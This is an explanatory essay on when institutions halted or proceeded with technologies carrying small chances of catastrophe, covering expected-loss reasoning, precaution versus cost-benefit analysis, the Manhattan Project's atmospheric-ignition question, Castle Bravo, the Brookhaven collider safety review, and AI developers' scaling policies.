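# When have institutions halted a technology over small chances of catastrophe?

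## What counts as halting a technology over a small chance of catastrophe?

Since the 1940s, governments, laboratories, courts and companies have several times had to decide whether to proceed with a technology or experiment that someone thought had a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Sometimes they stopped the work or suspended it, but often they went ahead, with or without formally assessing the danger. The cases run from the first atomic bomb test in 1945 to the delays that AI developers imposed on their own models in 2026. They matter beyond their own fields because plans for managing dangerous technology often assume that protections will be ready by the time they are needed, and past decisions are the best available evidence on whether that happens.

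A simplified version of the decision goes like this. A committee has to approve or refuse an experiment. Its advisers report that the chance of the experiment killing everyone on Earth is at most one in a million. A natural first step is to work out the *expected deaths*, meaning the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For a world population of eight billion:

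1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the chance of catastrophe by the number of deaths for the safety reports on a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and argued that such reports should take the result seriously. In Kent's argument, if the committee knew that its experiment would kill exactly 8,000 people, for example from radiation, it would surely refuse to go ahead. Kent then needs only two assumptions that risk analysts ordinarily make: a gamble is no better than getting its average result for certain, and losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Together they imply that a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 8,000.

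Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the same question at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". Another objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay defending the view that larger harms deserve attention at lower probabilities, replies that it matters who is raising the concern. That is reasonable, but it leaves the difficulty of deciding whose concerns deserve a hearing.

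### Why the figure does not settle the matter

A committee that accepts the sum must still interpret the words "at most". A *risk estimate* is a figure for how likely a harm is. A *risk bound* is an argued upper limit on that probability, which may be far lower, or zero. Bounds are often based on something not having happened. For example, cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, which limits how likely similar collisions in the Brookhaven machine are to destroy a planet. By contrast, the figure of three in a million that a magazine attributed to a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project was an estimate, though Kent thinks it was unjustifiable.

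Kent proposes testing a bound on risk by asking whether the committee would go ahead if it knew that the true risk equalled the bound. If it would, the bound is reassurance enough. If not, the committee needs something more, such as a good theoretical reason to think that the catastrophe cannot happen at all. Because the risk figure is a bound, the 8,000 is also only an upper limit on expected deaths, and the advisers' best guess might well be zero.

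The ceiling itself may be in the wrong place. *Model error* is the chance that the argument behind a risk figure is wrong, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for it. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the advisers' argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The advisers have supplied only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument holds. In the paper's example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a critical flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. With the same guesses, the committee's one in a million only doubles, to about two in a million and 16,000 expected deaths. The same chance of a mistake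 therefore raises the risk by a larger factor when the reported risk is smaller.

There may also be no proper basis for estimating a probability. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), a study of how governments handled a century of hazards, uses "risk" only when analysts know the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them. It uses "uncertainty" when they cannot attach probabilities, and "ignorance" when no one has thought of some of the outcomes. Advisers on a wholly new experiment may face uncertainty or ignorance in these senses and still produce a number.

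The expected loss is far larger if it includes people who would never be born. In a deliberately crude calculation, Kent assumes that ten billion people are alive at any time, each living a hundred years, for the billion years that the Earth has left. That makes 10^17 future lives, so a one in a million chance of losing them is an expected loss of a hundred billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people now alive are counted. Kent concedes that counting future lives is controversial, and suggests that people test their own view by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Those who answer no will leave future lives out of the calculation.

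### Global catastrophes and local accidents

A *global catastrophe* is harm on the scale of civilisation or the human species. American law makes much the same distinction. Since 2022, *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the United States Code has defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation "at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It has a separate term, "catastrophic incident", for a disaster that overwhelms an area. A reactor meltdown or the loss of a space shuttle is at most a local disaster of this kind.

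Global and local cases are useful for different reasons. The global cases match the committee's question most directly, and they can show how institutions respond to warnings. They provide very little evidence about whether the warnings were sound, because no technology has yet wiped out civilisation, and no one would be left to record it if one had. Local accidents have happened many times, so we can compare warnings with results and sometimes work out a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases.

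Pooling cases of local accidents with cases of possible human extinction can produce a misleading base rate. After a local accident, engineers can find the cause and regulators can change the rules, and a limited harm or near miss can serve as a *warning shot* that reveals a larger danger. Extinction allows no such learning. The people at risk also differ, since a reactor's neighbours can organise, sue and vote, while a risk spread over all humanity has no obvious constituency. A base rate is only as good as its *reference class*, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. If someone combined forty reactor closures with two colliders and concluded that institutions usually stop, the conclusion would mainly reflect how institutions treat reactors.

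### Which decisions belong in the record

A case belongs in the comparison if someone warned people who could stop the activity that it might cause a catastrophe. This excludes warnings that never reached anyone with the power to act, and dangers that nobody foresaw. For example, the European Environment Agency says that until 1974 no one had recognized even the possibility that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could open a hole in the ozone layer, so earlier manufacturers could not have weighed that risk.

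The rule also excludes many technologies that people dropped for unrelated reasons. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects dozens of examples of what he calls technological restraint, a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development or at least from use. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. France abandoned hovertrains because of conflicts of interest among the state elite. Other cases are mixed. Worries about both risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft, for example. The rule requires only that people considered the catastrophic risk, not that it decided the matter, which is often hard to establish.

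Any list compiled this way will be lopsided. Maas points out that failures of arms control are well remembered while weapons that nobody built are little known, so historians probably undercount restraint. The record of cases where institutions went ahead is probably skewed too, because official inquiries document the warnings that came true, while those that came to nothing are forgotten. The share of known cases that ended in a halt is therefore not a reliable guide to how often institutions halt.

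Bans on harms that are already certain or visible, such as landmines or leaded petrol, show that states can act on such harms, but they are not precedents for acting on a small chance of catastrophe. Surgeons can count the people maimed by mines, and doctors could measure the lead in children's blood, so a government considering such a ban is deciding whether to give up something useful to end an ongoing injury. A committee weighing a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe has no victims to count. If it refuses to let the technology proceed, it will probably never learn whether there was any danger, because only the catastrophe itself could prove the refusal right. Visible harm does not guarantee quick action either. The European Environment Agency found that the gap between the first credible warning and effective action was usually years or decades, and in some cases more than a century.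 Inspectors and doctors, for example, were issuing clear warnings about asbestos from 1898. But in those cases delay at least brought more evidence.

Within the cases that remain, there are four outcomes:

- *Stopped*: the institution abandoned or banned the activity, which had not resumed by December 2026.
- *Paused and resumed*: the institution suspended the activity and later restarted it, with or without new safeguards.
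- *Went ahead after review*: someone formally examined the risk, and the activity proceeded.
- *Went ahead over dissent*: the activity proceeded although qualified people objected that the risk was too high or badly assessed.

A *moratorium* is an agreed or ordered suspension, usually for a limited time, and can lead to either of the first two. Formal reviews often provoke dissent, so some cases fit both of the last two descriptions, and anyone tallying them fairly has to note the overlap and count each case once. These categories don't measure whether the decision was right. If the committee's risk really is one in a million and it goes ahead, there will be no catastrophe 999,999 times out of a million, so one should expect a harmless result whether the decision was reckless or sensible.

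### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

People who want the committee to refuse usually appeal to the *precautionary principle*, loosely the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The standard text, Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This weak version permits precautions but does not say when to stop. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, is much stronger and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under Wingspread, the committee's advisers would have to show that the experiment is safe, and "at most one in a million" might not be enough. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version forbids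 everything, because refusing also carries risks, as when banning a drug leaves patients untreated. His objection is strongest where the dangers on each side are of similar size, and weaker where one option is well understood and the other is not. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) formalizes the latter case by adding to the list of known possibilities a residual one that stands for everything the analyst failed to think of. The safer option is preferable if its advantage in the residual case, multiplied by the weight the analyst gives that case, exceeds the riskier option's advantage in the known ones.

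*Cost-benefit analysis* is the usual alternative, and Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, recommends it as more principled. It puts every consequence on a single scale, normally money, weights each by its probability, and approves the activity if the benefits exceed the costs. The American judge Richard Posner applied this to the Brookhaven collider, with a risk of extinction that also came to one in a million over the machine's ten-year life. He put the scientific benefits at $2.1 billion, the construction and running costs at $1.7 billion, and the loss from human extinction, discounted to the present, at $500 trillion. The expected loss from extinction was therefore $500 million, and the collider's total costs exceeded its benefits by $100 million. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop CERN's Large Hadron Collider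 through the courts, repeated the calculation with inputs that were no less plausible. With annual benefits of $350 million instead of $250 million, and a human life valued at $35,000 instead of $50,000, the benefits of the same machine exceeded its costs by $1.1 billion. At $5 million a life, the value that economists infer from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, the expected loss would be around $30 billion. The article concludes that the method sheds little light on such cases. The method does at least show that the answer here depends much more on the price put on extinction than on the physics.

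The two approaches can agree about pausing. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) weighs costs against benefits in a model where society learns about a technology both by building it and by waiting. Since building is irreversible, going slowly has the added benefit of preserving the option to halt later if the evidence turns out to be bad. *Technology Speed Limits* also concludes that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature, because continued development had taught people a great deal and had not caused significant harm.

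### The safeguards-first assumption

The committee can only accept or refuse the odds its advisers report, but people who build a technology can often change the odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the danger from AI development depends heavily on what developers and governments do. He rejects the picture of it as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Much of what developers and governments can do is put *safeguards* in place, which are technical or institutional measures that prevent or contain the harm. The *safeguards-first assumption* is that adequate safeguards will exist before a dangerous capability does.

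The assumption is older than AI, and people seldom state it. The European Environment Agency suspected that asbestos and benzene lacked health monitoring because officials had made a similar assumption, presumably that evidence of any harm would appear in time for them to act. In AI, the assumption has become more explicit. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained if-then commitments, under which a model that reached a given level of dangerous capability would trigger stricter safeguards. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy was that the company would pause if it could not put the required measures in place before reaching the next level.

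The policy worked in part. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version, it reported that it had activated the safeguards for one such level in May 2025, at reasonable cost. But it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it thought the measures for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. The new version therefore separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, retains that division. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", which suggests he was not confident that safeguards would otherwise be ready in time.

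The policy's history shows that the assumption can be either a forecast that safeguards will be ready in time or a promise that the work will wait if they are not. When an institution halts work because a safeguard isn't ready, the forecast was wrong but the institution has kept its promise. Someone arguing about AI who doesn't distinguish the two can cite the same case as support for either side.

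Testing the forecast requires knowing, for each case, when the activity first became able to cause the harm and when a working safeguard was in place. A case supports the forecast if the safeguard came first and worked. It counts against the forecast if the safeguard came later, most clearly when an accident prompted it, or if the safeguard was in place but failed. An activity that ran without protection and hurt nobody doesn't support the forecast, because the outcome was luck. A sound proof that the catastrophe was never possible doesn't support it either, because there was nothing to guard against.

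## Why did the Manhattan Project go ahead after asking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere?

Kent thinks physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, were the first people to seriously consider whether their own experiment could end life on Earth. They went ahead because the theorists who studied the question became convinced that it could not. It is less clear how good their reasons were by July 1945, or whether anyone outside a small circle had a chance to disagree.

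The question came up at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, at a meeting of a few theoretical physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already thinking beyond the atomic bomb, which gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei (fission). He wanted a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. He asked whether a fission bomb that could ignite a tank of heavy hydrogen might also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

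Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, which the science writer John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned.

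Oppenheimer and Compton talked at a lake in Michigan, where Compton was on holiday. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates the visit to July 1943, but Bethe's account and Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) place it in 1942. Compton later wrote in his memoir that he had insisted the bombs must never be made without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea (quoted in CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test*, 2025, via the philosopher Toby Ord). Because the two men feared that Germany was building its own bomb, they decided to continue the work while they studied the danger.

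### Why nitrogen does not burn

For a nuclear reaction to spread through the air, each newly heated region would have to produce energy faster than it lost it. The bomb heats the surrounding air until some nitrogen nuclei move fast enough to collide despite their electrical repulsion. Two nuclei that fuse can form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which fly apart with up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. These fragments strike and heat nearby nuclei, which then fuse more often.

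The nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them, however, and hot electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. The outcome depends on a ratio that the physicists called the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

If it is above one, the reaction dies out.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch and that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV. Energy losses still exceeded energy production at every temperature. But the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, and was only about 1.6 just beyond 10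 MeV. They called this a "disquieting feature", in a passage quoted in Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

A temperature of 10 MeV is more than a hundred billion degrees, while a bomb heats the air to a few million. LA-602 also estimates that a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius would have to reach 10 MeV for a reaction to keep going. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and LA-602 estimates that at most 1 per cent of that energy would be available. The first atomic bomb got its 20 kilotons from the fission of little more than one kilogram. A larger fireball would also lose more energy, because X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off more of the electrons' energy.

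The abstract of LA-602 says that this last effect makes a chain reaction in air "impossible", but the closing paragraph says only that it would be "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread. It mentions a "distant probability" that some less simple mode of burning could keep itself going. The three physicists had analysed a reaction advancing through the air as a plain front, and could not rule out a more complicated process that nobody had described. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

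### What the physicists knew before the test

LA-602 dates from 1946, after the first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Its caveats would be alarming in a safety report written before that test. The Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, lists the report under April 1946, while other citations give August. Popular accounts that place it six months before the test are wrong, possibly through confusion with earlier work.

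A calculation much like the one in LA-602 very probably existed before Trinity, but it is uncertain what margins it gave or whether it carried the same caveats. Bethe checked the problem in 1942, and Teller gave it to Konopinski at Los Alamos. Bethe remembered the answer as "absolutely clear" before the test. Later references mention an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. In the laboratory's official history, the philosopher David Hawkins wrote that the question received careful attention early in the project. He also wrote that at 3 MeV, far hotter than any bomb could make the air, energy losses exceeded production by a factor of 60. But he was writing in 1947 and may have relied on LA-602.

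Experiments had also tested only one side of the energy balance. According to Wiescher, secret wartime experiments at a University of Notre Dame accelerator confirmed Compton's estimates of how fast a fireball would lose energy. Nobody had measured how fast nitrogen would produce it. Wiescher and Langanke therefore conclude that the physicists could not have ruled out ignition at the time. They also report that Compton and Oppenheimer had agreed at the lake that more experiments were needed to confirm that the air was safe. The most relevant experiment was not possible until the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator that could measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why they mattered. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily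 than LA-602 had assumed, so the report had erred on the side of safety.

Teller thought the first test had been the riskiest. In October 1945 he told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the conclusions available before Trinity had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts" than those he could now offer about a hydrogen bomb. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so it suited him to make the earlier test look worse, but his claim fits the order in which the evidence arrived.

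### The three-in-a-million figure

The often-repeated claim that the Manhattan Project calculated a three in a million chance of destroying the world comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, based on her interview with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than approximately three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million was therefore the limit, and the supposed estimate was slightly below it. An addendum to Horgan's interview misstates the figure as one in three million, which is a ninth as large.

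The article caused little stir. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air and the oceans. Bethe replied that there had never been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The government asked the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to look into Dudley's warning, and he agreed with Bethe. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the oceans contain.

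Bethe was right about the physics, but his certainty in the 1970s is a poor guide to what anyone could have known in 1945. When the bomb was still new, according to Time, he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely". That weaker claim is more natural for someone who had no measurements of the main reaction.

Kent rejects Buck's figure because LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe, nor anything from which to derive one. But he inferred that Compton had probably given Buck the number, since as far as Kent knew, Compton never corrected the article, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with all of humanity. In the 1970s, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, answering Kent through a colleague, Bethe instead suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and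 called it "far, far too large". Nautilus raises the possibility that part of the interview never took place, since many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Compton's silence is weak evidence. He died in 1962, long before Dudley made the number controversial, and may have seen no reason to write to a Sunday supplement. The number is suspicious anyway, because a real calculation would be very unlikely to come out just under a limit chosen beforehand. At most, it shows how much risk one of the project's leaders thought he could accept in wartime, so it should not count as the project's risk estimate. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

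### Who had a say

It is doubtful that anyone was responsible for checking whether the project had met Compton's condition and had the power to stop the test if it had not. Without such a person, the condition was not a real stopping rule. Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations, and "even less" Konopinski's better ones, which was why Compton still worried after the war. If Bethe was right, Compton never checked whether his own condition had been met. Buck's version, in which the project continued because the calculation came out below the limit, implies that he did. In Bethe's account, the matter was closed once the theorists were satisfied, and no one separately decided whether their answer was good enough for a risk of that size. The condition is known mainly from what Compton wrote and said more than a decade later, when he knew that the bomb had not ignited the atmosphere.

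The main evidence of doubt inside the project comes from Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*. *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a blog post that quotes the book at length, says Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. According to one of Ellsberg's sources, Fermi said before the test that ignition would take a miracle, and put the chance of a miracle at about ten per cent. This account is second-hand, and the remark sounds like a joke. Bethe remembered Fermi offering bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, and thought he was only trying to relieve the tension. Whatever he believed, Fermi took part in the test. The evidence of dissent is too thin to stop Trinity from being classed with the cases that went ahead after review.

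Hawkins seems to have given two different accounts. In his official history, he wrote that "science and common sense" assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere, though he allowed that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained. Years later he told Ellsberg that, before Trinity, nobody had confirmed by calculation that the chance was zero, and that the experimental physicists would have known that a calculation could be wrong or leave something out. The two accounts are compatible if the first is about the result of the calculation and the second is about how far to trust it.

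The question reached some people above the theorists. James Conant, the president of Harvard and an official overseeing the project, watched the test. The length of the flash stunned him, and his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited, which people around him had joked about a few minutes earlier. According to the 2018 blog post, there is no record that the scientists ever told a president. Missing records prove little about a secret wartime project, but nothing suggests that anyone asked the White House to weigh the risk. The project could not have consulted Congress or the public without revealing the bomb, and the rest of the world was exposed to the same danger.

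Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed one of the original reasons for accepting the risk. Compton had weighed the risk against a Nazi victory, which he said would have been the lesser evil if the danger was real. The theorists saw no need to reconsider the risk after the surrender, since they thought there was no longer any danger. On the morning of the test in July, Bethe was worried instead that the initiator he had helped to design, which starts the chain reaction, would not work.

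Hitler did hear of a similar danger. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction could be kept under control with certainty, and getting no final answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Some people have since claimed that he rejected the bomb for this reason. Nautilus gives a different reason, that German scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and the money went to rockets. Germany's failure to build a bomb is therefore not a case of an institution stopping over a small chance of catastrophe.

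An outside expert objected once the bomb was public. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote to Bethe that he feared the coming underwater tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific might ignite the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". His concerns reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, but the tests went ahead that summer. Their commander, Admiral William Blandy, assured the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the sea.

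### Castle Bravo

Eight years later the same laboratory got a related calculation badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini on 1 March 1954, a US hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6, and Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* gives the expected range as 4 to 6.

The designers misjudged the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Lithium comes in two forms. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses very readily. The designers relied on this reaction and treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, as almost inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, releasing a tritium nucleus and another neutron each time. The bomb therefore had far more usable fuel than its designers expected.

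Fallout reached Marshall Islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat that had been outside the declared danger zone. *Experiment in Annihilation* puts the number of people poisoned by radioactivity at several hundred. The zone, set before the explosion, failed as a safeguard partly because it was too small for the actual explosion. The test series continued with five more shots.

Bravo alone does not show that Trinity was reckless, because the two calculations had different aims. The Bravo designers were trying to predict what would happen, so they could err in either direction. The physicists who did the ignition calculation were looking for the worst case, so they exaggerated every danger they could think of. They also had a wide margin. Heating their 57-metre ball of air would have taken roughly 25,000 megatons, more than a thousand times Bravo's yield. An error of two and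 a half times would not have used up a safety factor of 60, although it would have wiped out the factor of 1.6 that applied at the most extreme temperatures.

The kind of mistake is the more worrying comparison. By 1954, Los Alamos had several more years of experience and had already exploded a hydrogen bomb, but its physicists still dismissed a reaction that turned out to matter. Exaggerating the rates of known reactions gives no protection against one that has been left out. LA-602 allowed for an omitted reaction only in its sentence about some "less simple" way of burning.

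## Why did particle colliders start despite fears that they could destroy the Earth?

Two particle colliders went ahead because the laboratories that built them asked physicists to review the dangers, the physicists found none, and no government or court stopped the projects. Unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, the reviewers could point out that the Moon and other bodies have survived cosmic rays, fast particles from space that sometimes have far more energy than any collider can supply. This argument is strong but has gaps, and much of the debate was about whether physicists could close them.

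The first machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, which smashed gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The second was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, which mostly collides protons.

### Black holes, the vacuum and strangelets

People worried that a collision might start a disaster in one of three ways. First, it might squeeze matter into a microscopic black hole, which would absorb its surroundings and grow. Second, if empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, as some physicists have speculated, a violent enough collision could create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Third, a collision might produce a *strangelet*, the possibility that received the most attention at Brookhaven.

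Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier, and particles that contain it normally decay within about a nanosecond. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter with roughly equal numbers of all three might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of such matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positive, and convert them into more strange matter. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe the result as a ball with roughly the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel other nuclei and gather electrons as an ordinary nucleus does.

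Kent lists five conditions for a strangelet disaster:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Negatively charged strangelets can be stable, or at least long-lived.
3. The collider can produce one.
4. The strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding matter.
5. It then fuses with nuclei in a runaway reaction that consumes the Earth.

Physicists had theoretical reasons to doubt the first three conditions. Nobody had found strange matter. Surface effects should make small lumps unstable, and the strange quark's extra mass should leave strangelets with a positive charge. Collisions at RHIC would also be so energetic that a fragile lump was unlikely to form. But Kent thinks the last two conditions would be plausible if the first three held, so the theoretical case for safety depended on at least one of the first three being false.

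### The Brookhaven review

The public argument began when Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, wrote to *Scientific American* about black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the July 1999 issue that black holes were not a credible worry. He then mentioned strangelets, "apparently as an afterthought" according to *The Black Hole Case*, as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible" but compared strangelets to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. The *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a surge of media inquiries.

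Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek to assess the dangers. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), found no reason to delay the machine. They calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be 10^22 times too weak to form a black hole, even on generous assumptions. To assess the risk to the vacuum, they relied on a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, which implied that about 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us.

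The committee's main evidence against a strangelet disaster was that cosmic rays had not turned the Moon into strange matter. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its rock directly, and both the rays and the rock contain iron. The committee estimated that 10^28 energetic collisions between iron nuclei had taken place there, compared with the 2 × 10^11 gold collisions that RHIC would produce in ten years.

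### Where the comparison with nature needs extra assumptions

Gold is rare in cosmic rays and on the Moon, so the committee had to assume that iron was a reasonable substitute. Most of the lunar collisions also had less energy than RHIC's, but the committee did not think that mattered much, because theory suggested that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets.

The difference in speed was a more serious difficulty. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon, a moving nucleus hits a stationary one, and the debris keeps moving at close to the speed of light. A fast strangelet might break up in the lunar rock before it could slow down and start growing. The Moon could therefore have survived even if RHIC's strangelets were deadly.

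Dar and colleagues avoided this problem by considering the rare occasions when two cosmic rays meet nearly head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in the surrounding gas until it collapsed into a star, which they would then convert, releasing about as much energy as a supernova or more. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this, Dar and colleagues derived a limit of 10^-19 on the chance that a single RHIC collision would make a dangerous strangelet. Over ten years:

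10^-19 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^-8

This argument has a gap of its own, because it needs strangelets to last the millions of years that a star takes to form. One that decayed after a ten-millionth of a second would vanish harmlessly in space, but at Brookhaven it would have had time to stop in matter and begin to grow. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described possible flaws of this kind, while accepting that the theoretical arguments were unaffected. The committee conceded the point in a revised version of its review in 2000, and thanked both Kent and Wagner for correspondence about it. The bounds in the revised review vary enormously with the natural collisions that stand in for RHIC's:

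| Natural collisions used for comparison | Upper limit on the chance of disaster in ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, on the Moon, at lower energy | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, on the Moon, at lower energy | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Iron on iron, on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 10^-5 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 1 |
| Cosmic rays meeting in space (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10^-8 |

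A limit of 1 rules nothing out, so the lunar collisions most like RHIC's provide no reassurance by themselves. All the lunar figures also assume that some strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive on the Moon. Busza and colleagues admitted that a worst-case analysis left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They thought the worst cases were contrived and that theory ruled out a disaster anyway.

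### How the committee withdrew its reassurance

The first version of the review, from October 1999, was more confident even though its lunar bounds were about ten times weaker. One of them allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and the committee said this bound left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent suspects that the committee confused two claims. On the assumptions behind that bound, if RHIC were going to produce one dangerous strangelet, the Moon would already have collected about 10,000 of them, so its survival shows that disaster at RHIC was not close to certain. But if the chance at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number collected by the Moon would be just one, with a 37 per cent chance of none, so the Moon's survival is quite compatible with that level of risk.

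Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their limit allowed, RHIC would produce about one dangerous strangelet in that time on average, so a run that long could well destroy the Earth. Kent calculated that even over ten years, their limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths.

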